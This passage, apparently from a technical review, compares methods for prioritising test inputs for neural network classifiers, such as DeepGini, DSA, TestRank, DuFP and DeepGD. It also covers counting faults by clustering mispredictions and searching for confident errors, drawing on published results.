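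Li and colleagues (2026) left TDPR out of their comparison because it needs saved checkpoints, and they used finished networks without them. Outside evaluators will often lack checkpoints too, and may also lack the training data that DuFP needs. TestRank needs only outputs and labels, but it is the most vulnerable of these methods to an unrepresentative set of known failures.

### The case for simple techniques

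Bao and colleagues proposed nearest neighbour smoothing as an alternative to TestRank that needs less labelling and computation. They reused TestRank's experimental design, with three networks for each image collection, and added collections of handwritten digits and clothing for a total of 15 networks. TestRank learned from between 1,500 and 10,000 labelled images per collection, while smoothing used none. Smoothing achieved the highest APFD on 12 networks and TestRank on 3. Smoothing was also faster, ranking the CIFAR-10 images in 27 seconds compared with 642 for TestRank.

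The count of 12 to 3 flatters smoothing, because it compares the best of eight variants with a single version of TestRank. A tester without labels can't know which variant will turn out best. The published scores also allow a comparison with one variant at a time:

| Method | Networks on which it beat TestRank, out of 15 |
| --- | --- |
| DeepGini without smoothing | 4 |
| DeepGini smoothed with the network's own vectors | 7 |
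| DeepGini smoothed with vectors from a separate network | 10 |

The simplest technique therefore did worse than the learned one on most networks, and the defence of simple techniques depends on smoothing with good vectors. Bao and colleagues concede that their method has no particularly significant advantage in effectiveness, and stress that it needs less computation and no labels. TestRank's three wins all appear to be on networks trained on uneven samples of the classes, which again suggests that it does best when errors cluster in weak classes.

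Their tests on corrupted images also give some evidence about what happens when new failures differ from the known ones. On the nine networks tested this way, TestRank's APFD averaged 1.4 points higher than plain DeepGini's on ordinary images, but about 0.3 points lower on corrupted ones. This would be consistent with TestRank having learned only from errors on ordinary images.

Later studies reported weaker results for smoothing. In the NCIP study it averaged 0.885 on ordinary data, compared with 0.883 for DeepGini, and Li and colleagues (2026) found that it made DeepGini's ranking slightly worse on five of six ordinary pools. The networks may explain some of the difference, because weaker networks leave more errors for neighbours to correct. Bao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers were right on 66–70% of images, compared with 89–96% in the NCIP study.

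The case against learned rankers has held up better. TDPR uses both labels and training history, but in the NCIP study it scored lower on average than DeepGini on ordinary data. It did best on adversarial images. NCIP and DuFP don't train a ranker, and they mostly beat the simple scores in their developers' own tests.

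## Which methods find mispredictions fastest

Many of the results so far come from people testing their own methods. Weiss and Tonella had no new ranking to promote when they repeated the DeepGini study in 2022, so their results are a good historical baseline.

They compared 39 rankings, of which 24 use neuron coverage, 10 use surprise adequacy, and the other five are DeepGini, maximum softmax, margin, entropy and Monte Carlo dropout. They report 32,200 trained models but tested the rankings on only 400 of them, 100 for each of four datasets. The other 31,800 appear to be copies that they retrained in a separate experiment on active learning. Still, 100 networks per dataset is far more than most studies use, and it let them check whether a difference between two rankings could be explained by random variation in training.

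For each network, they ranked the ordinary test set and then a larger pool that also contained corrupted inputs. The corrupted images were, for example, blurred, noisy or flipped, and the corrupted film reviews had typos, wrong autocompletions and badly chosen synonyms. The table gives the APFD in per cent, first for the ordinary test set and then for the larger pool. A random order scores about 50.

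| Ranking | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Maximum softmax | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.4 / 90.6 | 83.7 / 73.1 | none | 60.4 / 56.6 |
| DSA (raw scores) | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 51.3 / 70.4 | 49.7 / 59.6 | 50.3 / 49.9 | 51.3 / 50.0 |
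| Basic neuron coverage | 38.6 / 45.0 | 41.3 / 45.4 | 48.6 / 46.5 | 26.5 / 30.8 |

DeepGini and maximum softmax never differ by more than 0.3 points. Weiss and Tonella tested all 741 pairs of rankings for significance and found no real difference between DeepGini, maximum softmax and entropy. All three clearly beat the surprise and coverage rankings. Monte Carlo dropout, with 200 runs per input, did best on corrupted images of digits and clothing but was 13 points behind DeepGini on uncorrupted film reviews.

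Adding corrupted digits to the pool hurt DSA more than DeepGini, although surprise methods look for unfamiliar inputs and might be expected to do relatively well on corrupted ones. DSA's score, converted to AUC, fell from 0.93 to 0.71, while DeepGini's fell only from 0.99 to 0.90. On clothing, DSA stayed at 0.80 while DeepGini fell from 0.90 to 0.81, so the gap almost closed.

Most coverage rankings scored close to 50, but basic neuron coverage scored below 50 on all eight pools. Reversing an order changes its APFD from *a* to 100 − *a*. If Weiss and Tonella had put the film reviews with the fewest active neurons first, the ranking would have scored 73.5, the same as DeepGini. But the better direction differs between networks. When Li and colleagues (2026) ranked ordinary inputs by neuron coverage, the APFD was 28.1 for encyclopedia entries and 67.0 for house numbers. A tester without labels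 can't know which end of the order to start from.

### Old scores against newer methods

Li and colleagues compared DuFP, their combination of ambiguity and atypicality, with 22 other rankings. They ranked a clean, a corrupted and an adversarial pool for each of six datasets, for a total of 18 settings. Their networks were more modern than those of 2022 and included three transformers.

DuFP ranked first in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four. Behind it, the four classical softmax scores had average ranks between 5.8 and 6.7. The newer specialised methods had average ranks between 5.8 and 10.7, which Li and colleagues call unexpected. PRIMA, the specialised method that averaged 5.8, has results for only nine settings because its code didn't run on transformers.

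These averages include the adversarial pools, where the methods rank quite differently. On clean and corrupted data alone, the classical scores do even better. The next table counts how often each specialised method beat plain DeepGini on the clean and corrupted pools. It includes three recent methods that the previous section didn't describe: ATS (which looks for patterns in predicted failures), RTS (which filters out noisy inputs) and NSS.

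| Method | Clean and corrupted pools | Pools on which it beat DeepGini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DuFP | 12 | 12 |
| PRIMA | 6 | 2 |
| CertPri | 6 | 2 |
| RTS | 6 | 1 |
| DATIS (ranking step only) | 12 | 1 |
| ATS | 12 | 0 |
| NSS | 8 | 0 |

Excluding DuFP, that is six wins in 50 comparisons. Some were large, such as DATIS's 95.7 against DeepGini's 90.7 on the clean encyclopedia entries. CertPri's two wins, both on house numbers, were by about 0.2 and 0.1 points.

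DuFP's lead over DeepGini averages 2.4 points on the clean pools and 1.5 on the corrupted ones. Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 5.9% across all 18 settings, but it would be about 2.4% without the adversarial pools. Other researchers may not be able to reproduce a lead this small. For example, FAST, which removes misleading features, beat DeepGini by 2.4 points on ordinary data in its developers' experiments, but it did worse than DeepGini on all six clean pools in Li and colleagues' study.

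The APFD identity helps in reading these numbers. The CIFAR-10 network was right on 80.3% of the clean images, so the misprediction rate *m* is 0.197, and DeepGini's APFD was 0.772. Rearranging the formula gives

AUC = (APFD − *m*/2) / (1 − *m*) = (0.772 − 0.0985) / 0.803 ≈ 0.84

The same calculation gives an AUC of 0.86 for DuFP. A randomly chosen misprediction therefore comes before a randomly chosen correct prediction 84% of the time with DeepGini's one-line formula and 86% of the time with the more elaborate DuFP. In 2022, DeepGini's APFD on CIFAR-10 was six points lower, but the same identity gives an AUC of 0.80, less than four points lower. The rest of the APFD difference arises because the older network made more errors.

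Some APFD results can't be converted to AUC because the conversion depends on how many images the network got wrong. DeepGini's APFD for clothing drops from 83.7 on clean images to 54.8 on corrupted ones, which looks close to random order, but the paper gives the network's accuracy only for the clean images. If the network got half of the corrupted images wrong, an APFD of 54.8 would mean an AUC of about 0.60. If it got 80% of them wrong, the AUC would be 0.74, which is a useful ranking.

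### The first 200 labels

APFD scores the order of the whole pool, but a tester who can afford only 200 labels mostly cares about the inputs ranked first. In a study presented in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared 15 methods by counting the mispredictions among each method's first 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs. They averaged the four counts, so the highest possible result is 125.

The study covers 13 networks in 30 settings. The networks classify handwritten digits, sort film reviews into positive and negative, separate malicious Android apps from harmless ones, or predict a steering angle from a road image. Thirteen settings use the original test data. In the other 17, the pool differs from the training data, for instance because it contains corrupted images, apps from later years, or a different mix of classes.

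DSA was in the statistically best group in 21 of the 22 classification settings. It found 105.1 mispredictions on average, compared with 59.1 for DeepGini, 58.6 for entropy and 15.6 for random selection. Neuron coverage found 8.6, about half as many as random selection. DSA took about ten times as long as DeepGini.

| Setting | Accuracy | Random | DeepGini | LSA | DSA | Neuron coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
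| Digits, smallest network | 94.9% | 6.8 | 68.8 | 6.3 | 45.3 | 5.0 |
| Digits, largest network | 98.7% | 1.0 | 51.3 | 0.0 | 59.8 | 2.0 |
| Android apps | 99.2% | 0.3 | 36.0 | 4.0 | 88.3 | 2.8 |
| Film reviews, LSTM network | 85.5% | 18.0 | 63.5 | 11.8 | 124.0 | 0.8 |
| Corrupted film reviews | 75.0% | 34.8 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 120.8 | 0.8 |

The first row is the only classification setting where another method beat DSA. On the film reviews, as in the 2022 results, ranking by neuron coverage put correctly classified inputs first.

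For steering, Zhang and colleagues had fewer methods to compare, because the softmax scores and DSA need classes. Neuron coverage was in the best group in six of the eight settings and found 66.1 mispredictions on average, compared with 38.3 for random selection. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend DSA for classifiers and neuron coverage for networks that output a number.

The evidence for the steering result is weaker than it seems. Five of neuron coverage's six wins are for the same network, tested on five different pools. The study tested four networks on the ordinary road images. Neuron coverage won on two of them, and on a third it found fewer mispredictions than random selection (29.4 against 34.9). The study also left out Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, the usual ways to measure uncertainty when a network has no softmax output.

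The scoring also narrows the differences between methods. Zhang and colleagues counted a steering angle as wrong if it was off by more than a threshold, and averaged the counts over 11 thresholds from 0° to 25°. At 0°, practically every output counts as wrong, which adds about 11 mispredictions to each method's average regardless of which inputs it selects. Without those 11, the averages would be roughly 55 and 27.

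### Why the studies disagree about surprise

Raw DSA scores performed much worse than DeepGini in 2022 and much better in 2026, while DSA was no better than chance in the DuFP study. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025), which studied adversarial inputs, DSA and two coverage rankings each reached the highest APFD in some experiments.

The DuFP result is the easiest to explain, because Li and colleagues ranked inputs by surprise coverage, using the additional method, rather than by raw surprise. Their APFDs for DSA on clean and corrupted data all lie between 49.3 and 50.5. Surprise coverage bins the scores, which makes the ranking much worse, so these results are not evidence against ranking by raw surprise.

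Weiss and Tonella's raw scores can't be dismissed in this way, but they describe the whole order, while Zhang and colleagues looked only at the top. A pool of 25,000 film reviews would contain about 4,070 mispredictions at the error rate of the 2022 networks. DSA's APFD of 66.2 means that the average misprediction was 34% of the way down the list. If the first 200 reviews were all mispredictions, the others would only have to be 36% of the way down on average to give the same score. Both studies could therefore be right if DSA is excellent at the top of the order and mediocre overall.

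Zhang and colleagues' test with larger budgets fits this account. For one film review network, they also tried budgets of 500 to 1,000. The share of DSA's choices that were mispredictions fell from 95% to 81%, while DeepGini's fell only from 50% to 47%. If DSA's share kept falling, DeepGini would eventually overtake it, but the study didn't test budgets large enough to show whether that happens.

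The studies also implemented DSA differently. Li and colleagues computed it from the activations of all the intermediate layers, whereas Weiss and Tonella say the usual practice is to use one or a few hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues refer readers to an online repository for their choice of layer. The early experiments with altered digits showed that this choice can matter a lot. In the 2026 study, DSA's count on ordinary digits also varied across three closely related networks, from 45.3 to 78.5.

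Randomness in training may also have affected the results. Weiss and colleagues found that surprise scores can be highly sensitive to it, though DSA varied less than LSA in their tests. Zhang and colleagues ran DSA only once per setting, whereas the 2022 study used 100 retrained copies.

### More errors than uncertainty can find

DSA's result on film reviews is hard to explain. The LSTM, an older type of text network, mispredicted an average of 124 of the 125 reviews that DSA selected. However, these mispredictions formed only about two clusters of similar reviews.

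With two classes, the predicted class always has a softmax score of at least 0.5. An uncertainty ranking puts the predictions with scores closest to 0.5 first, and if the scores are roughly calibrated, about half of these predictions should be wrong. DeepGini's results fit this estimate on the four networks tested with ordinary reviews, where between 48% and 55% of the inputs it chose were mispredicted.

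To do better, a ranking has to pick out predictions that are more likely to be wrong than right. DSA did this in all 15 two-class settings, where between 66% and 100% of the inputs it chose were mispredicted. The 100% was for Android apps from 2019. The network misclassified fewer than 4% of the apps in that pool, but it misclassified every app DSA chose, even with a budget of 200.

This would be useful beyond testing. When there are only two classes, switching a wrong prediction to the other class corrects it. A developer could therefore switch the predictions at the top of DSA's list, without labelling anything, and get a more accurate classifier. In the test with larger budgets, switching the predictions DSA chose would have corrected an average of 610 film review predictions and made 140 correct ones wrong. The net gain of 470 correct predictions would have raised the network's accuracy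 by 1.9 percentage points.

As Kim and colleagues defined DSA in 2018, it scores a new input using the class that the network predicts, never the true one, so it should have no information about the right answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to measuring closeness to the boundary between classes, where errors are more common. This would explain an error rate like DeepGini's, but it is hard to see how it could explain 99%. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result either, because LSA measures that more directly and found 11.8 mispredictions on the same network and reviews, fewer than random selection.

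The paper offers no other reason. Before anyone relies on the size of DSA's lead, another group should repeat the experiment with a scoring program that has no access to the test labels. A tester can also check the lead on a new two-class task by labelling just the first 50 inputs from a DSA ranking and the first 50 from a softmax ranking. If the published rates carry over, the DSA batch will contain almost 50 errors and the softmax batch about 25.

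## Whether more mispredictions mean more distinct faults

Suppose two testers each label 100 images for a driving network. The first finds 100 mispredictions, all caused by glare from a low sun. The second finds only five, one each from glare, fog, a wet road, a plain grey trailer and a child in a costume. The first tester did twenty times as well by the usual measures, but found one fault, which the first two or three images would have revealed, while the second found five. The remaining glare images show that the problem is common and can serve as examples for retraining, but they don't reveal the other four faults.

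Researchers can count the faults in an ordinary program by tracing each failure to a faulty line of code. A neural network has no such line, so they count clusters of similar mispredictions instead.

### Counting faults by clustering

Aghababaeyan and colleagues do this for images in six steps.

1. Run the network on the training and test images and collect every image it gets wrong. The training images provide more examples from which to form groups.
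2. Pass these images through VGG-16, a separate network trained on ordinary photographs, and record 512 values from one of its inner layers. These values describe features such as shapes and colours. Add the true class and the predicted class as two more.
3. Reduce the 514 values to fewer dimensions with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together. In the original space the points lie too far apart for clustering to work well.
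4. Apply HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats each dense region of points as a cluster and the points in sparse regions as noise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other settings, and keep those that give the tightest and best separated clusters.
6. Delete the noise and count each cluster as one fault. A test set reveals a fault if it contains at least one image from that cluster.

They applied this to six pairs of networks and datasets, trying more than 500 combinations of settings for each. One CIFAR-10 network misclassified 1,707 test images, which fell into 187 clusters. The other five pairs had between 85 and 177 clusters.

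### Do more errors bring more clusters?

Zhang and colleagues used a similar procedure when they compared 15 methods, so each result includes a count of errors and a count of clusters, both averaged over budgets of 50 to 200 labels.

| Pool | Random: errors / clusters | DeepGini: errors / clusters | DSA: errors / clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, LeNet-5 network | 1.0 / 0 | 51.3 / 8.3 | 59.8 / 11.8 |
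| Same network, adversarial digits added | 61.3 / 11.3 | 118.3 / 16.5 | 125.0 / 6.8 |
| Android apps from 2019 | 5.3 / 0.8 | 46.5 / 7.0 | 125.0 / 17.5 |
| Film reviews, LSTM network | 18.0 / 3.0 | 63.5 / 3.0 | 124.0 / 2.3 |

On the ordinary digits and the apps, the methods that found more errors also found more clusters. On the film reviews, DeepGini found three and a half times as many errors as random selection but no more clusters, and DSA found almost seven times as many errors in slightly fewer clusters. When the pool contained adversarial digits, every input DSA selected was misclassified, but these errors came from fewer clusters than the errors in the random selection.

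The film reviews may have few clusters because a classifier with two classes can make only two kinds of mistake, calling a good review bad or a bad one good. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Android classifier also has two classes and DSA's errors there formed 17.5 clusters.

DSA was in the statistically best group for errors in 21 of the 22 classification settings, but for clusters in only 12. It still found the most clusters on average, 10.2 compared with 6.9 for DeepGini. These averages are a little uncertain because some of the published counts can't be right. For one Android network, random selection is listed with 0.25 errors but 4.25 clusters, and two different film review pools have identical cluster counts for all 15 methods.

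Random choice scored zero on ordinary digits because of how the method counts faults. Random choice found one error on average, and that error must have had some cause, but a single point can't form the dense region that the method counts as a fault.

### Diversity against coverage

If similar errors tend to share a cause, a tester might find more faults by choosing inputs that differ from one another. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this with geometric diversity, which measures how much space a set of images spans. Let *V* be a table with one row per image and one column per VGG-16 feature. Then

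geometric diversity = det(*V* *V*ᵀ)

which is the squared volume of the box-like shape whose edges are the rows of *V*. With two features, images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. Moving the second image to (0.8, 0.6), closer to the first, lowers the score to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and two identical images score 0. The score is also 0 whenever the set has more images than features, so large sets need a layer with more features.

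For each of the six pairs, the researchers drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They then calculated, for each size, the rank correlation between a set's diversity and the number of faults it revealed.

Geometric diversity had a statistically significant positive correlation with faults in all 30 cases. A simpler measure, based on how much each feature varies within the set, did in 10 of the 30. Seven measures of neuron coverage and surprise coverage did in 18 of 210 cases combined. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the misprediction rate, so more mispredictions don't explain the link between diversity and faults.

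The link is weak, however. For four of the six pairs, the 20 correlations with geometric diversity lie between 0.25 and 0.39, so diversity accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the number of faults.

These correlations also vary surprisingly little. If the true correlation were 0.31 (the average of these 20), experiments with 60 independent sets would mostly give values between 0.05 and 0.53, and about a third would not be statistically significant. The coverage correlations do vary that much. Until another group has repeated the experiment, the 30-out-of-30 result probably overstates how reliable diversity is.

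Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that selecting test inputs for diversity alone helps testers little. Sets chosen for maximum geometric diversity revealed an average of 3.95 clusters across all 30 settings, compared with 4.01 for random sets. This is not very surprising, because when a network is right on 95% of a pool, a diverse selection consists mostly of inputs it predicts correctly.

### Searching for errors and variety together

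*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) combines diversity with uncertainty using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate solutions and keeps the best.

1. Draw 700 random sets of inputs, each as large as the labelling budget.
2. Give each set two scores, its average DeepGini and its geometric diversity.
3. Combine sets in pairs, joining the more uncertain inputs of one to the more uncertain inputs of the other.
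4. In many of the new sets, find the 2% of inputs with the lowest DeepGini. Replace the half of these that add least to the diversity with random inputs.
5. Keep the best sets and repeat, for 300 rounds.
6. Discard every set that another set beats on both scores. From the rest, choose the one closest to an imaginary set with the highest value of each.

They tested DeepGD on the same six pairs as before and scored it by test relative coverage, counting faults instead of mispredictions. The table shows their results averaged over the pairs.

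| Method | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 11.8% | 20.7% | 30.8% |
| DSA | 30.2% | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| DeepGini | 42.3% | 53.7% | 67.8% |
| ATS | 42.5% | 54.0% | 66.5% |
| Maximum softmax | 44.2% | 55.8% | 70.2% |
| DeepGD | 47.3% | 58.2% | 72.0% |

DeepGD did best, but most of its advantage over random choice comes from its use of uncertainty. Maximum softmax ignores diversity, yet with 100 labels it found almost four times as many faults as random choice. DeepGD's search for diversity added about three points to that, and less with larger budgets.

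The table also doesn't show that maximum softmax and DeepGini, which nearly always tie when researchers count mispredictions, can differ when they count faults. On one digit network with 100 inputs labeled, maximum softmax found 41% of the possible faults and DeepGini found only 28%. DeepGD found 42%, which looks like a large lead over DeepGini but a negligible one over maximum softmax.

DeepGD takes between 200 and 850 seconds, while the two softmax scores take about five. It also selects a set of inputs without ranking them. A tester whose labelling budget grows from 100 inputs to 300 has to run the search again, and the new set may leave out inputs the tester has already labelled.

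The comparison favours DeepGD in one respect, because DeepGD chooses varied images using VGG-16 features and the researchers used the same features to form the clusters that count as faults. If VGG-16 separates two groups of images that the network under test gets wrong for the same reason, DeepGD gets credit for two faults.

A retraining experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use the clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues added 300 selected images to the training data and measured accuracy on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered copies of the test images. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.8 percentage points with DeepGD's more varied images, 7.3 with those chosen by maximum softmax and 7.1 with DeepGini's.

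### Other ways to get variety

Adaptive test selection (ATS in the table) selects for variety in the softmax outputs instead of the images. It builds its set step by step, favoring uncertain inputs whose pattern of class scores differs from the patterns already in the set. If the set already contains an image for which the network gives similar scores to cat and dog, ATS favors an image with similar scores for ship and truck over another split between cat and dog. ATS needs no separate network to extract features. But if fog and glare both lead the network to give similar scores to the same two classes, the outputs are alike and ATS does not favor including both. In the DeepGD experiments, ATS found about as many faults as DeepGini.

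Distribution-aware test selection (DAT) uses a detector to divide the pool into inputs that resemble the training data and inputs that don't. It takes the inputs DeepGini rates most uncertain from the first group and picks at random from the second, so the unfamiliar inputs it chooses aren't all ones the network is most uncertain about. Its designers meant it for retraining, but it was in the best group for clusters in 7 of Zhang and colleagues' 22 classification settings.

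DAT's clearest success was on film reviews with larger budgets, from 500 to 1,000 labels. It found an average of 193 errors in 16.7 clusters, while DSA found 610 errors in 2.7 clusters. DAT's smaller set of errors is much more useful to a developer who wants to know what kinds of review confuse the network. But on the ordinary digits, DAT found less than one cluster per network, while DeepGini found between 8 and 13. DAT also found no more errors there than random choice did, so it performs poorly when its division of the pool doesn't help.

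*TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) divides the whole pool into regions before anyone knows where the errors are. The method compresses the inputs, clusters them, and trains a neural network to tell which cluster an input belongs to. It repeats this for many combinations of compression and clustering techniques. For each combination, it finds the two clusters that the network has most trouble telling apart, and it keeps the combination for which that pair is easiest to separate.

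The resulting map doesn't depend on the network under test, so testers can reuse it for other networks that work on the same data. They can also build it for a network that outputs a steering angle, or for one whose internals they can't see. But the map contains no information about errors, so testers have to label inputs from each region, or know how an earlier version of the network failed, before they can tell which regions need more testing.

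De Vita and colleagues evaluated the map with artificial faults, using a program called DeepCrime to alter how a network is built or trained. The causes of these faults are known, unlike the causes of clusters of natural errors. A selection from their regions containing 9% of the inputs exposed the planted faults with a probability of 100%, compared with 65% for a random selection of the same size. But they grouped the regions by their ability to expose the faults, so the result is good evidence that revealing inputs are concentrated in a few regions, and weaker evidence that a tester with an unlabelled pool could pick out those regions in advance.

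### Is a cluster a fault?

Most of these comparisons assume that each cluster has its own cause. Two groups tested this by retraining a network with 85% of the inputs in one cluster, then measuring its accuracy on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. Accuracy starts at zero because every clustered input is a misprediction. If each cluster does have its own cause, retraining should raise accuracy on the chosen cluster and have little effect on the others.

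Zhang and colleagues tried three random clusters per dataset. For digits, accuracy rose by an average of 67 percentage points on the chosen cluster and 21 on the others. The gains were 87 and 19 points for road images, 81 and 32 for Android apps, and 79 and 16 for film reviews. Aghababaeyan and colleagues did the same for the ten largest clusters of two CIFAR-10 networks. The gains were 67 and 28 points for one network and 69 and 30 for the other.

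So the inputs in a cluster tend to share a remedy. This is weaker than sharing a cause, because training on some images usually helps a network classify others that look similar and have the same correct label, whatever made it fail. The check also can't show whether the procedure has split one fault in two. Suppose two of the 187 clusters for a CIFAR-10 network were halves of the same fault, and retraining on one raised accuracy by 67 points on both. The second half would be one of the 186 other clusters, and would raise their average gain only from 27.7 points to 27.9.

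Such splits are likely when a network has learned a wrong rule. If it identifies camels by sand, it will misclassify horses on beaches and cows on dunes. Because Aghababaeyan and colleagues' procedure uses the true class as one of its features, it pushes the horses and the cows towards different clusters, although one repair to the training data might fix both errors.

The clusters also depend on which network extracts the features. Zhang and colleagues tried three language models on the same misclassified film reviews and rated the clusters on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means tight and well separated. The clusters scored 0.92 with RoBERTa, 0.43 with ELECTRA and 0.11 with BERT. They chose RoBERTa, which is reasonable if the aim is clear clusters, but a clear cluster needn't match a cause. Replacing UMAP, which reduces the dimensions of the features, with a simpler method lowered the score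 from 0.92 to 0.13. UMAP has a setting for how closely it may pack the points, so some of the tightness may come from UMAP and not from the reviews.

The most serious safety objection concerns the noise, the 3% to 9% of test mispredictions that Aghababaeyan and colleagues deleted because they belonged to no cluster. For the house number network, this removed 213 errors and left 147 clusters. If each of the 213 errors had its own cause, the network would have 360 faults instead of 147. The researchers acknowledge that they count only common faults and underestimate the total, but they consider this acceptable because faults that cause frequent mispredictions matter more.

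That is a sensible priority for a developer who wants to raise accuracy. But a fault that causes only one error in a pool will nearly always be classed as noise. In the DeepGD experiments, finding all 213 of those isolated errors would not have improved a method's score.

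## Errors the model makes with confidence

A confident misprediction is a wrong output with a high score. Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs gives a photograph of a dog a score of 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog". The photograph's DeepGini score is 1 − (0.99² + 0.01²), or about 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.5 for two classes. If 7,000 of the 10,000 photographs in the pool have a top score above 0.99 and the other 2,999 are less certain, DeepGini ranks the dog photograph 3,000th, and a tester who labels only the first 1,000 will miss the error.

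This order is reasonable if the scores are calibrated. About 70 of every 7,000 predictions that a calibrated network scores at 0.99 are wrong, so labeling one of them has only a 1% chance of revealing an error. But the softmax score doesn't help a tester find those 70 errors, because the 6,930 correct predictions have the same score.

An overconfident network makes more than 70 such errors, often because of its training data. If annotators labelled most of the huskies as wolves, the network learns to do the same. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes how a missing subgroup can create a misleading correlation. In its example, all the dogs in the training photographs are black, and all the cats are white or brown. A network can separate the two classes by colour alone, and it will then confidently call a white dog a cat. A network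 can also make confident errors on inputs unlike anything in its training data, because the softmax scores still add up to 1 and one class can get nearly the whole total.

### The search for unknown unknowns

Researchers were looking for confident errors years before DeepGini. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) called them "unknown unknowns", a phrase they took from Donald Rumsfeld. A "known unknown" is a case the model is uncertain about.

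Attenberg and colleagues gave the example of a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Suppose 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier is right on 95% of pages of each kind. In a random sample of 20,000 pages, about 20 would contain hate speech. The classifier would miss about one of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless pages. Labelling the pages the classifier is least certain about finds more errors, but Attenberg and colleagues objected that those pages are exactly the wrong place to look for unknown unknowns, the errors a model makes with confidence.

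In one study, researchers paid people to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. Participants submitted web addresses and earned up to 50 cents for each error, with more money for errors the classifier made more confidently. In the hate speech task, about 27% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that participants found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless.

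The comparison makes the game look more effective than it was, because players saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, and the 27% excludes pages they looked at and discarded. The stronger result is that a new model could learn to classify the pages players found accurately, which suggests that those pages reflected systematic gaps rather than isolated oddities.

Lakkaraju and colleagues replaced the players with a search through an existing pool.

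1. Keep only the inputs that the model assigned to one critical class with a confidence above a threshold, which was 0.65 in their experiments.
2. Divide these inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
3. Label one input from each group.
4. Keep choosing the group with the best combination of errors found so far and a bonus for having few labels, and label another input from it.

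The search uses a bandit algorithm, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. One of the classifiers it was tested on was a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple tests. When the tree classified photographs of cats and dogs, the search used few labels on white cats, which were in the training data, and many on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were not. It did better than selecting images at random, labelling the least confident predictions first, or choosing the images least similar to the training data.

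The search works only if the errors are concentrated in a few groups and the available features distinguish those groups. If the errors are spread evenly, labelling one input doesn't help a tester decide where to look next. Each choice also depends on the labels so far, so the tester can't compute the whole order in advance, as they could with a ranking.

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, objected to using a confidence threshold of 0.65 to define "unknown unknowns". Even a calibrated model gets about 35% of its predictions wrong at that confidence, so many of these errors are ones the scores predict. They proposed dividing the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidence scores. If a tester labels 100 inputs with a confidence of 0.9 and finds 30 errors where 10 were expected, the ratio is 3, a sign of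 overconfidence.

Their own search favours confident errors that are spread across the pool. With 100 labels for 1,000 cat and dog photographs, its median ratio was 1.6 times that of the bandit search. On two of the three text collections, where the classifier was most overconfident just above the threshold, their search did about as well as starting with the least certain predictions.

A later paper, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, proposes using an algorithm to learn simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, then asking crowd workers to find cases that contradict those rules. In the cats and dogs example, one rule might be "white animals are cats", and a picture of a white dog would contradict it.

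### Images bred to defeat the rankings

*Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether prioritization methods find confident errors. It compared eight methods with random selection on handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), using two network architectures for each dataset. The only method not already mentioned, multiple-boundary clustering and prioritization (MCP), groups inputs by their two highest-scoring classes and picks evenly from the groups.

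A genetic algorithm created difficult test images. It started from a real image, made 200 copies with small changes in brightness, contrast, blur or noise, and recombined and altered the most promising ones for up to 200 rounds. One version searched for images that the network still classified correctly but with nearly tied top scores. The other searched for images that the network got wrong with a score above 0.95, or above 0.5 for CIFAR-100.

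The labelling budget was 10% of the original test set, and the researchers added the same number of bred images to each pool. The table shows average test relative coverage for the first two pools. The last column shows the share of the added confident errors that each method found.

| Method | Original pool | Correct but uncertain images added | Share of added confident errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
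| Random selection | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| ATS | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| MCP | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| TestRank | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Coverage fell by an average of 52.49% when the pool contained the correct but uncertain images, and by 39.80% when it contained the confident errors. Both averages include random selection. The largest fall was 86.85%, for maximum softmax with the uncertain images. The preprint and the journal version, *Assessing the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), both give this figure.

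The design makes the first drop almost inevitable for the softmax scores, because there were as many uncertain images as labels. A ranking that put all those images first would use every label on them and find no errors.

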